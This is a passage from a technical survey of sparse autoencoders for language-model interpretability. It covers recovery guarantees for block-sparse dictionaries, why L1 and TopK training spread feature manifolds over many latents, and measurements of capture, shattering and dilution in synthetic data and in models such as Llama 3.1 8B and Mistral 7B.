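Grouping raises the number of active coordinates for which recovery is guaranteed from 14 to 36, but the experiments use 120. Dalili and Mahdavi assume the condition in their model of activations. With 20 active blocks, it requires a coherence below 1/39. By the Welch bound, at most 139 blocks of width six can have a coherence that low in 768 dimensions. Together they have 834 dimensions, barely more than the 768 of a complete dictionary. In the 4,096 dimensions of Mistral 7B, 4,096 blocks of width six could satisfy the condition with up to 14 active blocks.

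The coherence guarantee is conservative, but some dictionaries do limit how many active blocks any method can always recover. Eldar and colleagues combine two orthonormal bases of a complex space, the standard basis and a blockwise Fourier basis. With blocks of width three in 768 dimensions, each basis has 256 blocks, and the coherence is 1/16. If every sixteenth block of the standard basis is active with the same coordinates, the resulting vector can also be written with 16 active blocks of the Fourier basis. No method can therefore recover every 16-block signal from this dictionary, while the coherence condition guarantees recovery for up to eight active blocks. But this ambiguity requires exact alignment, which random coordinates would almost never produce.

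### Restricted isometry

Coherence looks at pairs of blocks and then assumes that all their overlaps add up in the worst way. Restricted isometry looks at whole sets of active blocks. The constant $\delta_s$ is the smallest number for which

$$(1-\delta_s)\lVert z \rVert^2 \leq \lVert Dz \rVert^2 \leq (1+\delta_s)\lVert z \rVert^2$$

holds for every code $z$ with at most $s$ active blocks. It says how far the dictionary can stretch or shrink any such code. Ayaz, Dirksen and Rauhut (2014), in *Uniform recovery of fusion frame structured sparse signals*, restate a theorem that the mixed-norm program succeeds if $\delta_{2s} < \sqrt2 - 1$, or about 0.41. The theorem also covers noise, which the coherence result above does not. The error is at most a constant times the noise level, plus a term for whatever part of the code lies outside its $s$ largest blocks.

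Random matrices satisfy this condition with far more active blocks than coherence allows. If we read the 768 entries of an activation as measurements of the hidden coordinates, the number of measurements needed for $s$ active blocks out of $G$ is of the order

$$s \log(G/s) + s b .$$

In the GPT-2 setting this is $106 + 120 = 226$. For 120 single atoms out of 24,576, the corresponding count $k\log(m/k)$ is 639. Both are below 768, but the formulas leave out a constant. If the constant were 2, the blocks would need 453 measurements and the single atoms 1,277, so only the blocks would fit within 768.

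A trained dictionary is not a random matrix, however, and it is hard to check whether it behaves like one. Eldar and colleagues note that computing restricted isometry constants is NP-hard in general. Aceska, Bouchot and Li (2016), in *Local Sparsity and Recovery of Fusion Frame Structured Signals*, add that there is no known way to build suitable matrices with a reasonable number of rows without randomness.

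### What the grouping is worth

Ayaz and colleagues prove that on the order of $s\log(G/s) + sb$ measurements are also necessary for the mixed-norm program to recover every $s$-sparse signal. The proof constructs many clearly different sparse signals by varying both the active blocks and the coordinates inside them. After $m$ measurements, these signals become separated points in a ball of at most $m$ dimensions, which can hold at most $9^m$ of them. Taking logarithms gives one term for the choice of blocks and another for the coordinates. Because the constants are small, the bound requires only 13 measurements for 20 of 4,096 blocks of width six, whereas uniqueness alone requires 240.

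The first term is the number of bits needed to name the support, which we can compute exactly. There are $\binom{4096}{20}$ ways to choose 20 blocks, so naming them takes about 179 bits. Naming 120 atoms out of 24,576 takes about 1,089 bits. Knowing the groups saves about 910 bits per activation, and the number of coordinates stays at 120.

Describing the grouping takes about 241,000 bits, but this is done only once, and the savings exceed it after about 265 activations. The calculation assumes that an active feature uses all six of its coordinates. If each feature needed only one atom, naming the 20 atoms would take 231 bits. A block code would save 52 of those bits but would store 100 unnecessary coefficients.

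Grouping also makes active features easier to distinguish from interference. Suppose 20 blocks are active in a random dictionary, each with a coordinate vector of length $t$ spread evenly over its six atoms. Each active coordinate then has size $0.41t$, and interference on an inactive atom typically has size $0.16t$. Of the more than 24,000 inactive atoms, about 280 would receive interference larger than $0.41t$, which is more than twice the 120 active atoms. If we score whole blocks instead, a typical active block scores about $1.06t$, and the chance that any of the 4,076 inactive blocks scores that high is about one in 2,000.

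### When incoherent subspaces reduce the number of measurements

The coherence results use the angles between blocks as a property of the dictionary. Fusion-frame recovery asks a related question. The signal is a list of vectors $x_j$, each from a known subspace $W_j$ of $\mathbb{R}^d$, with only $s$ of them nonzero. We observe $n$ weighted sums

$$y_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, x_j ,$$

and each $y_i$ is itself a vector in $\mathbb{R}^d$. An activation is the case $n = 1$ with all weights equal to one.

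If the subspaces are orthogonal, one measurement is enough, because projecting $y_1$ onto $W_j$ and dividing by $a_{1j}$ returns $x_j$. Subspaces that overlap generally need different weights to be told apart. Boufounos and colleagues measure both effects with the fusion coherence $\mu_f$, the largest product, over all pairs of subspaces, of the overlap between the two subspaces and the overlap between their columns of weights. The mixed-norm program recovers every signal with fewer than $(1+1/\mu_f)/2$ active subspaces. With a single measurement, all columns of weights overlap completely, so $\mu_f = \mu$ and the condition is the same as before.

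With more measurements, incoherent subspaces help a great deal. An earlier bound required on the order of $s \log G$ random measurements, whatever the angles. Ayaz (2018), in *Sparse Recovery of Fusion Frame Structured Signals*, proves that for a fixed signal and random weights of $\pm1$, it is enough to take on the order of

$$(1 + \Lambda)\, \log G\, \log(sb)\, \log(1/\varepsilon)$$

measurements, where $\varepsilon$ is the allowed probability of failure. To compute $\Lambda$, take any subspace, add up its coherences with the other subspaces in the support, and choose the subspace for which this sum is largest. For 20 active blocks at the Welch floor, $1 + \Lambda$ is about 2.7, compared with a factor of 20 in the earlier bound. Ayaz and colleagues prove a version in which one random draw of the weights works for every sparse signal. Their sufficient number of measurements is still larger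 than the number they can show to be necessary.

If each measurement is a single number, incoherence does not reduce the number of measurements needed. The lower bound $s\log(G/s) + sb$ holds for every choice of subspaces, even orthogonal ones. A scalar measurement can apply unrelated weights to the coordinates of different subspaces, so it does not reflect the angles between them.

The vector-valued theorems are hard to use for activations. They need several measurements of the same vectors $x_j$ with different, known weights, but a feature's coordinates change from token to token. With only one measurement, Ayaz's bound can apply only if its unspecified constant is tiny, because $\log G \log(sb)$ alone is about 40 in the GPT-2 setting.

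Boufounos and colleagues also study typical signals, with random Gaussian coordinates in each active subspace. They show that the probability of failure falls exponentially as the dimension of the subspaces grows. For well-chosen weights and a random support, the number of active subspaces can grow in proportion to $n$, whereas coherence guarantees only allow on the order of $\sqrt n$. The theorem assumes that the active columns of weights are linearly independent, so it needs at least as many measurements as active subspaces, which again excludes a single activation.

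One family of dictionaries avoids this obstacle. If the blocks come from vectors in $\mathbb{R}^{128}$ through the identity-matrix construction that Calderbank and colleagues review, we can rearrange an activation into 128 rows of six numbers. Each row is then a weighted sum of the six-dimensional coordinate vectors, which gives 128 vector-valued measurements. Even then, the probability bound is uninformative for six-dimensional subspaces, because its exponent is at most a quarter of the subspace dimension. With 4,096 subspaces, the bound falls below one only when that dimension is above 33.

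### Selecting blocks in one pass

An autoencoder with blocks multiplies the activation by an encoder matrix once, computes a score $\lVert E_g x \rVert$ for every block and keeps the $s$ blocks with the highest scores. It doesn't compute a residual or refit. If $E_g = D_g^\top$, these are the scores from the first step of block orthogonal matching pursuit, but the autoencoder uses them to choose all $s$ blocks.

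This makes the worst-case condition stricter. Every active block, including the weakest, now has to score higher than every inactive one. If the lengths of the active coordinate vectors range from $t_{\min}$ to $t_{\max}$, the earlier inequalities guarantee this when

$$(2s-1)\mu < \frac{t_{\min}}{t_{\max}} .$$

At the Welch floor, the weakest active block would have to be at least 96% as long as the strongest when six blocks are active, and at least 44% as long when three are. The greedy method has no such requirement.

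The random dictionary with 20 active blocks of equal length $t$ is a typical case. If the overlaps are treated as Gaussian, the strongest of the 4,076 inactive blocks scores about $0.82t$ and the weakest active block about $0.77t$, so a single pass that keeps the 20 highest scores gets about one block wrong per activation. The greedy method starts with the strongest active block, which scores about $1.35t$, and each correct choice removes a source of interference. When only one active block is left, it scores about $0.85t$ and the best inactive block about $0.17t$. The single pass would usually miss an active block of length $t/2$, which would score about $0.6t$, but the greedy method could still find it after removing the stronger blocks.

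*Group Model Selection Using Marginal Correlations* (2012) analyses a one-pass rule of this kind for regression, which scores each group by its correlation with the data. The rule works if both the worst-case and the average coherence between groups are small, and it takes only as much compute as a single matrix multiplication. However, the signal itself creates a noise floor of order $\mu \lVert z \rVert \sqrt{\log G}$. For 20 blocks of length $t$ at the Welch floor, this is about $1.1t$ before constants, slightly more than the length of each block.

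A learned encoder can use a matrix other than $D^\top$, but this does not always help. In a tight dictionary, which covers all directions evenly, $D_g^\top$ already has the lowest average squared interference of any linear readout that recovers $z_g$ without error when only block $g$ is active. An encoder could improve on it by learning which features tend to occur together, which the greedy method ignores.

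Dalili and Mahdavi acknowledge that the greedy guarantee, which assumes noiseless activations and a known dictionary, does not cover their autoencoder. Their theorem shows that when a single feature's activations are spread evenly over a sphere in its subspace, the best solution sends almost all of them to one block. Extending the theorem to activations with several features would require a proof that the encoder selects the right blocks, which they leave out of scope.

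## Why flat sparse autoencoders spread one subspace over many latents

A flat sparse autoencoder must build each feature's subspace from single latents because it has no blocks to select. The number of latents this takes depends on how many may be active at once.

### A circle worked by hand

Suppose a feature's activations fill a circle of radius $t$ around the origin of a plane, and each activation must be reconstructed by one latent with a non-negative coefficient, to within an error of $t/10$. If the latent's direction makes an angle $\varphi$ with the activation, its best coefficient is $t\cos\varphi$ and the remaining error is $t\sin\varphi$. The error stays within the limit up to $\varphi = 5.74$ degrees, so each latent covers an arc of 11.48 degrees. Since $360/11.48 = 31.4$, covering the whole circle takes 32 latents. If coefficients could be negative, each latent would also cover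 the opposite arc, and 16 would be enough. For an error of at most $t/100$, the number of latents with non-negative coefficients rises to 315.

With two active latents, three non-negative directions at 120 degrees to each other rebuild the circle exactly. Every point lies between two neighbouring directions. If it is at an angle $\theta$ from the first, its coefficients are

$$a_1 = t\,\frac{\sin(120^\circ - \theta)}{\sin 120^\circ}, \qquad a_2 = t\,\frac{\sin\theta}{\sin 120^\circ} ,$$

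and both are non-negative. A second active latent therefore cuts the number of latents from 32 to three and removes the error altogether.

### The covering bound

Dalili and Mahdavi extend this calculation to a feature whose subspace has $d_i$ dimensions. They ask how many unit directions $N$ a dictionary needs so that every activation of the feature with length $t$ lies within $\varepsilon$ of the span of some $k$ of them. Their theorem states that for $k < d_i$

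$$N \geq C \left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d_i - k)/k} ,$$

where $C$ depends on $d_i$, $k$ and the feature but not on $\varepsilon$. It requires a richness condition, which is that the feature takes every direction in its subspace within some angle $\rho$ of a fixed line through the origin.

The proof compares areas on the unit sphere in the feature's subspace. Only the part of a span inside this subspace helps, so we can first project every atom onto the subspace. From $N$ atoms we can choose at most $kN^k$ sets of $k$ or fewer. The points within $\varepsilon/t$ of one set's span form a band, whose area is at most a constant times $(\varepsilon/t)^{d_i-k}$. Together the bands must cover the region that the richness condition guarantees, and the area of this region does not depend on $\varepsilon$. So $N^k$ must grow at least as fast as $(t/\varepsilon)^{d_i-k}$, and taking the $k$th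 root gives the theorem. For a full circle with one active latent, the constant is 1. The bound is then 10 latents at an error of $t/10$, while the circle actually needs 16 when signs are free.

The exponent falls quickly as $k$ grows. For a six-dimensional feature, making the error ten times smaller has the following effect on the bound.

| Active latents $k$ | Exponent | Growth of the bound |
|---|---|---|
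| 1 | 5 | 100,000-fold |
| 2 | 2 | 100-fold |
| 3 | 1 | 10-fold |
| 4 | 1/2 | 3.2-fold |
| 5 | 1/5 | 1.6-fold |
| 6 | none | six atoms give zero error |

Non-negative latents need one more direction, as the circle did. Seven directions suffice for six dimensions, with at most six active at a time.

Some real features may not meet the richness condition. If the weekdays occupy only seven points of their circle, they contain no arc, and one latent per day is enough. Bhalla and colleagues describe the years in Llama 3.1 8B as a helix, which spans three dimensions but is still a curve. A curve has no area on a sphere, so the theorem does not apply with $d_i = 3$. With one active latent per point, covering the helix takes on the order of $t/\varepsilon$ latents rather than $(t/\varepsilon)^2$.

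An autoencoder is geometrically forced to spread a feature over many latents only if the feature has fewer active latents than dimensions. In the GPT-2 setting, 120 active latents shared among 20 features would leave six for each, just enough for a six-dimensional feature. Fewer active latents or higher-dimensional features would make spreading unavoidable.

Dalili and Mahdavi also extend the bound to activations with up to $s$ active features, each of length at most $t$, and noise of length at most $\eta$. They assume the block-recovery condition $(2s-1)\mu < 1$. By the interference bound, the theorem then still holds with $\varepsilon$ replaced by

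$$\varepsilon + \eta + \mu s t ,$$

as long as this sum stays below $t\sin\rho$. The extension is much weaker than the original theorem. The interference term does not shrink with $\varepsilon$, so demanding a smaller reconstruction error no longer makes the bound grow without limit. In addition, $k$ now counts all the active latents and not only those that serve this feature, because a latent for another feature usually has some component in this subspace too. With 120 active latents, the extended theorem would apply only to a feature with more than 120 dimensions.

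### Why the L1 penalty rewards extra directions

A basis of $d_i$ atoms can represent the feature exactly, but training may not converge to one. Dalili and Mahdavi study this for the L1 objective, with activations spread evenly over the sphere of radius $t$ in the subspace. For each decoder, they compute the average loss with the best possible coefficients of either sign, so no encoder can do better with that decoder.

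Let the decoder be an orthonormal basis $v_1, \dots, v_{d_i}$ of the subspace, and let the activation be $x = t\sum_j u_j v_j$ with $\sum_j u_j^2 = 1$. The L1 penalty shortens each coefficient by $\lambda$, as it does for a single direction, and sets it to zero if it is smaller than $\lambda$. When every coordinate $t|u_j|$ exceeds $\lambda$, the basis leaves the residual

$$r = \lambda \sum_j \mathrm{sign}(u_j)\, v_j ,$$

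which has length $\lambda\sqrt{d_i}$. Now add the unit direction $\tilde d = \sum_j v_j / \sqrt{d_i}$, which points along the diagonal of the basis. For activations whose coordinates are all positive, $\tilde d^\top r = \lambda\sqrt{d_i}$. Giving the new latent a coefficient $a > 0$ and leaving the others alone changes the loss by

$$-a\lambda\sqrt{d_i} + \tfrac12 a^2 + \lambda a .$$

For small $a$ this is negative whenever $d_i \geq 2$, so the new latent explains more of the residual than it costs in penalty. The change is most negative at $a = \lambda(\sqrt{d_i} - 1)$. The same holds for any unit direction in the subspace that is not plus or minus a basis vector. If $c$ holds its coordinates in the basis, the average loss falls by at least

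$$\frac{\lambda^2}{2}\bigl(\lVert c\rVert_1 - 1\bigr)^2 \Pr(\text{matching signs}),$$

where the probability is that every coordinate of the activation exceeds $\lambda$ and that the signs agree with those of $c$ wherever $c$ is nonzero. This probability is positive if $\lambda < t/\sqrt{d_i}$.

This lower bound understates the gain. On a circle with $t = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the point halfway between two basis vectors has coordinates $(0.707, 0.707)$. The basis alone gives a loss of 0.1314. Adding the diagonal latent and keeping the old coefficients lowers it only to 0.1306. If all the coefficients can change, the best code uses the diagonal latent alone, with coefficient 0.9, and the loss drops to 0.095.

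The cause is that the L1 norm changes when the axes rotate, so a point on the diagonal costs less when it has its own latent. For $n$ evenly spaced non-negative directions that rebuild the circle exactly, with $n \geq 3$, the average sum of coefficients is

$$t\,\frac{n}{\pi}\tan\frac{\pi}{n} ,$$

or $1.65t$ for three directions, $1.27t$ for four, $1.05t$ for eight and $1.006t$ for 24. Each further latent saves something, but the excess over $t$ falls roughly as $1/n^2$.

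The basis remains unstable even when a wide dictionary has spare latents. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that if the decoder contains the basis plus duplicates of its atoms, turning one duplicate towards the diagonal by an arbitrarily small angle lowers the loss, so the basis with duplicates is not a local minimum.

All of this concerns the best possible codes, which a one-pass encoder might fail to produce, but trained encoders also benefit from extra latents on the circle. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained L1-penalized ReLU autoencoders on points of a unit circle. As they added latents, each latent fired on a shorter arc and the loss fell slightly but steadily, levelling off only after dozens of latents.

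The argument does not carry over to TopK, because without a penalty on the size of the coefficients there is no shrinkage and so no residual for extra directions to reduce. If a feature occurs alone and at least $d_i$ latents are active, a basis already has zero loss, so extra directions cannot improve on it. The outcome is less clear when many features share the active latents. If one latent can reconstruct a point on a circle almost exactly, the second latent that a basis would need is free for another feature, so extra directions might again reduce the loss. Dalili and Mahdavi do not analyse this case, and they state that their result does not show that TopK training ends in a fragmented dictionary.

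### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues give names to the possible outcomes. An autoencoder captures a feature at precision $\varepsilon$ if there is one fixed set $S^*$ of at most $d_i$ latents such that

$$\Bigl\lVert x - \sum_{j \in S^*} a_j(x)\, d_j \Bigr\rVert \leq \varepsilon$$

for every activation $x$ of the feature. The set must be small, and the same latents must do the work everywhere on the feature. Two latents along the axes of the weekday plane would be an example.

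If the autoencoder allots more than $d_i$ latents to a feature, different latents can cover different regions of it, which is called tiling. Bhalla and colleagues compare tiling to place cells, hippocampal neurons that each fire when an animal is in a particular place. Tiling has two forms. In shattering, different regions activate nearly disjoint sets of latents, as with the 32 latents that take turns around the circle. In dilution, the active sets overlap heavily and several redundant latents cover each region. The circle would be diluted if each of the 32 latents fired within 45 degrees of its direction, so that about eight were active at every point. Shattered latents exclude one another, whereas in a diluted feature some pairs of latents tend to fire together and others exclude each other.

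All three arrangements can reconstruct the feature well, so reconstruction error does not distinguish them. But tiling makes single latents harder to use. Rotating all 32 directions by the same small angle gives an equally good tiling, and Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this is one reason training runs with different starting points find different latents. Increasing one latent also moves an activation in a straight line off the circle instead of around it.

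Their capture theorem gives conditions under which a fixed dictionary avoids tiling. It makes three assumptions:

- Some $d_i$ atoms span exactly the feature's subspace.
- The coherence $\mu$ of the whole dictionary is below $1/(2d_i - 1)$.
- The reconstruction error on every point of the feature is at most $\varepsilon$.

An idealised sparse decoder therefore captures the feature to within a constant times $\varepsilon$, and the constant grows without limit as $\mu$ approaches $1/(2d_i-1)$. The second assumption is the coherence condition for recovering $d_i$ active atoms, and the proof uses it in the same way. Any code that places weight on atoms outside $S^*$ incurs a penalty, so the weight remaining there is of the order of the error.

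Bhalla and colleagues make the idealising assumption that orthogonal matching pursuit computes the codes from the trained dictionary. This method can produce negative coefficients, but ReLU latents are never negative. Two ReLU latents can therefore represent only points in the wedge between their directions. They cannot capture a circle around the origin, but they can capture one whose centre is far enough from the origin for the whole circle to fit inside the wedge.

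The theorem also treats one feature at a time. Even if coherence were as low as the Welch bound allows, the same coherence condition would cover at most 14 active atoms in the GPT-2 setting, where 120 are in use.

Together, the two papers trace the problem to the choice of dictionary. Any $d_i + 1$ unit vectors in a $d_i$-dimensional subspace are linearly dependent, which requires a coherence of at least $1/d_i$. This exceeds $1/(2d_i - 1)$ for $d_i \geq 2$, so a dictionary that satisfies the capture theorem has exactly $d_i$ atoms in the subspace. But by the shrinkage argument, adding another atom there lowers the L1 loss. Dalili and Mahdavi similarly describe a relation between what a dictionary can represent and what the objective rewards. Bhalla and colleagues find mostly dilution in the language-model autoencoders they trained.

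### When extra latents go to one feature

A dictionary has a limited number of latents, and those that tile one feature are unavailable for others. Michaud and colleagues adapt a model that Ari Brill developed for the scaling of neural networks. They assume that each latent serves a single feature, that its direction lies in that feature's subspace, and that all the subspaces are orthogonal. The last assumption cannot hold in superposition, and they adopt it for convenience. The loss then splits into separate terms, and training reduces to choosing the number of latents $n_i$ for each feature so as to minimise

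$$\sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N ,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of activations that contain feature $i$ and $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss on the feature when it has $n_i$ latents.

If every feature is a single direction with a fixed strength, one latent is enough to represent each feature. The best use of $N$ latents is then to assign one to each of the $N$ most common features, so a wider autoencoder finds proportionally more features.

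Features that reward tiling can change this. Let the frequencies fall as $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, with the features in order of frequency, and let the loss on each fall as $L(n) = n^{-\beta}$. At the optimum, one more latent must bring the same gain wherever it goes, so $p_i n_i^{-(1+\beta)}$ is the same for all features that have latents. This gives

$$n_i \propto i^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1+\alpha}{1+\beta} .$$

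If $\alpha < \beta$, then $\gamma < 1$ and the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to $N$. If $\beta < \alpha$, then $\gamma > 1$ and the sum of $i^{-\gamma}$ converges, so the most common features keep a fixed share of all latents as $N$ grows. The number of features with at least one latent then grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. For $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, this exponent is 0.7, and the most common feature has about a third of the latents.

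A single feature can take up most of an autoencoder's latents if tiling it keeps reducing the loss. In a simulation by Michaud and colleagues, only the most common feature had this property, and $\alpha$ was 0.5. When $\beta$ was far below $\alpha$, an autoencoder with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

Tiling can also occur in the favourable case, $\alpha < \beta$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 2$, the model gives $\gamma = 0.5$. A dictionary of 24,576 latents would then find about 12,300 features, with an average of two latents each, but the most common feature would have about 110 latents.

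### Which case applies to real autoencoders

The answer depends on $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and neither is known for language models. To estimate $\alpha$, Michaud and colleagues look at how often latents fire in Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. When latents are ranked by frequency, the firing rates in two of the autoencoders fall with slopes of $-0.57$ and $-0.74$, from which they infer an $\alpha$ of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. By the formula $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, however, these slopes would make $\alpha$ negative, about $-0.4$ and $-0.3$, which the model does not allow. Tiling would also distort firing rates, because it splits one common feature into many rarer latents. Their second estimate, which they call highly speculative, uses the rate at which language models improve with size and puts $\alpha$ between 0.07 and 0.34.

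The estimate of $\beta$ comes from L1 autoencoders trained on points of hollow spheres. On spheres of dimension six to eight, the loss kept falling up to at least 10,000 latents, with $\beta$ around 0.05. This value describes the total loss, which includes the penalty incurred even by a single well-placed latent. That penalty is the same for every allocation, so only the excess above it matters. On the circle, the excess falls as $1/n^2$, which corresponds to $\beta = 2$. A similar estimate for spheres of dimension six to eight gives roughly 0.25 to 0.4, well above 0.05 but below an $\alpha$ of 0.5. By this estimate, circles would not stop an autoencoder from finding rarer features, but high-dimensional spheres might.

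The result changed when Michaud and colleagues varied the length of the activations between 0.5 and 2. The loss stopped improving at about $2d_i$ latents, the number needed for a basis with one latent for each sign of each axis. They consider varying length the more realistic case, since Engels and colleagues observed it in language models, and call this result probably the strongest argument against harmful scaling. They leave open whether real autoencoders are affected.

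Varying length does not remove the incentive in the L1 loss, because the diagonal latent reduces the penalty by the same fraction at every length. The obstacle is more likely the encoder. A ReLU latent fires when the projection onto its encoder direction exceeds a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, it fires within 26 degrees of that direction for points of length 1 and within 63 degrees at length 2, but never at length 0.5, so no single threshold can pick out the same narrow arc at every length. JumpReLU, a variant that sets a latent to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold, has the same limitation, and Michaud and colleagues saw the same plateau with it. TopK instead keeps only the largest latents. If the encoder has no offsets, scaling an activation by a positive number does not change which latents are largest, so TopK can keep the same narrow arcs at every length. The experiments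 with varying length did not include TopK, so the plateau is weak evidence about TopK autoencoders.

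## Measurements of fragmentation in trained sparse autoencoders

Theory does not determine how many latents training spreads a feature across. Experimenters can check which latents represent each feature in synthetic data, where they know its subspace, but in a language model they have to infer the subspaces from prompts, which makes the results harder to interpret.

### A benchmark with known manifolds

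Bhalla and colleagues placed 48 manifolds in a 128-dimensional space, each in its own randomly oriented subspace. They used six variants each of line segments, circles, flat disks, spheres, Möbius strips, helices, tori and Swiss rolls (sheets rolled into a spiral). They centred every manifold and scaled it to the same average size so that the largest would not dominate the reconstruction loss. Each activation was the sum of one random point from each of four randomly chosen manifolds, plus very weak noise. They trained TopK autoencoders with 512 latents on two million activations, at nine budgets from 3 to 25 active latents.

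The subspaces range from one dimension for a segment to four for a torus. Their dimensions add up to 126 in a 128-dimensional space, so the data fall just short of superposition, and a linear map could in principle separate the manifolds. The benchmark tests how TopK training uses about four latents per dimension, but not whether it can recover the subspaces of an overcomplete dictionary.

To measure capture, Bhalla and colleagues greedily pick the $n$ decoder directions that best explain a manifold's known contribution to the activations. They run the autoencoder on the full activations, keep only those $n$ latents and compute the restricted $R^2$,

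$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_j \lVert m_j - \hat m_j \rVert^2}{\sum_j \lVert m_j - \bar m \rVert^2} ,$$

where $m_j$ is the manifold's true contribution to activation $j$, $\hat m_j$ is what the $n$ latents reconstruct, and $\bar m$ is the mean of the $m_j$. A value near 1 means that the autoencoder has captured the manifold, provided that $n$ is no larger than the dimension of its subspace.

The score peaked at about four active latents and fell on either side. Bhalla and colleagues describe three regimes. At the lowest budgets, unrelated manifolds share latents and each manifold shatters. Intermediate budgets give capture, and high budgets give dilution. They track the change by counting the latents that fire on at least 10% of a manifold's points and measuring how far apart those points are. The 10% cut-off misses fine shattering. If 32 latents split a circle evenly, each would fire on about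 3% of the points and none would be counted.

Even at its peak, capture cannot be complete. The latents that TopK keeps are almost always positive, and two positive latents explain less than 75% of the variance of a centred circle because they reach only the wedge between their directions. With four active latents for four manifolds, there is only one per manifold on average, and two latents that take turns explain at most half of the circle's variance. A basis for all four active subspaces would have 10.5 coordinates on average. When Bhalla and colleagues analysed which latents fire together, they found the clearest separation between manifolds at about 8 to 16 active latents, which is closer to 10.5, so the best number of active latents depends on the measure.

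### When the budget falls below the dimension

Dalili and Mahdavi ran a synthetic test with real superposition, using 256 features in 768 dimensions. Each feature had a subspace of 1 to 16 dimensions, and four features were active at a time. All features had the same frequency and the same average squared length. If the subspace dimensions were evenly represented, they added up to about 2,100. They trained TopK autoencoders with 4,096 latents and counted how many latents supplied 90% of the squared length that the decoder placed in each feature's subspace.

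| Feature dimension | 1 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latents per feature, 64 active | 2.0 | 8.1 | 17.9 | 25.9 | 31.8 |
| Latents per feature, 32 active | 2.0 | 8.0 | 15.0 | 22.7 | 646.8 |
| Variance explained, 64 active | 99.5% | 98.1% | 96.6% | 94.6% | 92.6% |
| Variance explained, 32 active | 99.6% | 98.5% | 96.7% | 94.3% | 47.1% |

With 64 active latents, the counts stay close to two latents per dimension, as in the bases that Michaud and colleagues found in toy experiments with features of varying length. Flat latents can therefore recover a subspace, even in superposition. However, this dictionary had 4,096 latents for about 2,100 dimensions, which is also about two per dimension, so hardly any were left over for tiling.

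When the budget halves, the count for 16-dimensional features rises from 31.8 to 646.8, and the autoencoder loses half of their variance. Most of these latents must serve several features, because seven features with 646.8 latents each would use up the dictionary if they shared none. Some latents are probably counted only because their directions overlap slightly with the subspace. The jump therefore shows that the autoencoder no longer encodes these features well, but it doesn't show that hundreds of latents each cover a separate part of a feature.

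The covering bound does not explain why only the largest features fail. With 32 active latents and four active features, each feature gets eight latents on average, yet 12-dimensional features remain almost intact. A likely reason is that four features need about 33 coordinates on average, so 32 latents are only slightly too few on a typical input. Since all features have the same average squared length, a 16-dimensional feature has the smallest coordinates, and TopK drops the smallest ones first.

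Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, prove a related result for the L1 penalty. They consider an activation with a stable part along one direction and a Gaussian part of average squared length $b^2$, spread evenly over $k-1$ other directions. Even if the dictionary contains an exact basis for all $k$ directions, the average squared length of the code for the Gaussian part is at most

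$$b^2 \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\; \frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b} .$$

L1 shrinkage causes this because it removes a larger fraction of small coordinates than of large ones. With $\lambda = b/2$, the bound is 48% of $b^2$ for 16 directions and 5% for 64. Ma and colleagues prove a similar theorem for TopK. Sparsity can thus make a high-dimensional feature disappear from the reconstruction instead of spreading it over more latents.

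Tiling can also occur when the budget of active latents exceeds the dimension of the feature. In another test, Dalili and Mahdavi embedded a circle, a sphere and a helix in 64 dimensions and trained dictionaries of 256 latents. TopK and BatchTopK (a variant that applies the budget across a batch instead of to each activation) kept four latents active per input, more than the two or three dimensions of each shape, yet individual latents still responded to local regions. The L1 argument does not apply to these autoencoders, so this result is direct evidence that TopK training can fragment a feature when the dictionary has more latents than it needs.

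### Continuous concepts in Llama 3.1 8B

Bhalla and colleagues then studied layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using nine concepts that vary more or less continuously, including age, temperature, colour, weekday and year. For each concept, they collected activations at the last token of many similar sentences. They trained L1, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders on 500 million tokens. A Matryoshka autoencoder learns nested dictionaries of increasing size. The autoencoders had 32,768 or 65,536 latents (8 or 16 per dimension), and all but the L1 models had budgets of 64, 128 or 256 active latents. The analysis used only the 16 of the 25 listed configurations that explained more than 85% of the variance in the activations.

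The restricted $R^2$, averaged over concepts and autoencoders, kept rising as more latents were included and levelled off only when the number of latents was well above the dimension of each manifold. Bhalla and colleagues therefore place these autoencoders in the dilution regime.

This measurement is harder to interpret than the synthetic one because nobody knows what a concept contributes to a real activation. The activations also vary for reasons unrelated to the concept. For example, the weekday sentences mention different times of day, so latents that represent the time may account for part of the late rise. The average also hides differences between concepts and architectures.

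The responses of single latents show how the autoencoders divide up a concept. For the years, Bhalla and colleagues plotted the ten most relevant latents of each autoencoder. The latents responded smoothly to limited, overlapping ranges of years. Most autoencoders also had latents for the last digit of the year, which fired every ten years, and others for the decade. Ten last-digit latents and about twenty decade latents could identify all 199 years in the data. That is far fewer than one latent per year but many more than the three dimensions of the helix on which the years lie. A last-digit latent isn't a local detector, because it responds at many separate places along the helix.

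For the weekdays, they sampled points in the three-dimensional space around the activations and recorded which latent fired most strongly at each point. Different latents responded to different days. The boundaries between their regions depended on the architecture. TopK divided the space by angle, and the L1 autoencoder used linear boundaries. Having one latent per weekday is not necessarily a training failure if the model uses only seven positions on the circle.

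### Months, dates and near-duplicate latents

Dalili and Mahdavi found a similar division in the public autoencoder that Engels and colleagues trained on layer 8 of Mistral 7B. The months form a ring there, and 12 latents dominate different parts of it. Dalili and Mahdavi also found 77 latents that fire on at least 20% of the occurrences of some month and on less than 1% of other tokens. The 12 dominant latents supplied only 28% of the total activation of these 77. Three latents would be enough for the ring alone, but some of the 77 may encode other properties of the words, such as their spelling. This autoencoder has an L1 penalty and averages 285 active latents per token, so the penalty's incentive to add directions is a more plausible cause of the division than a tight limit on active latents.

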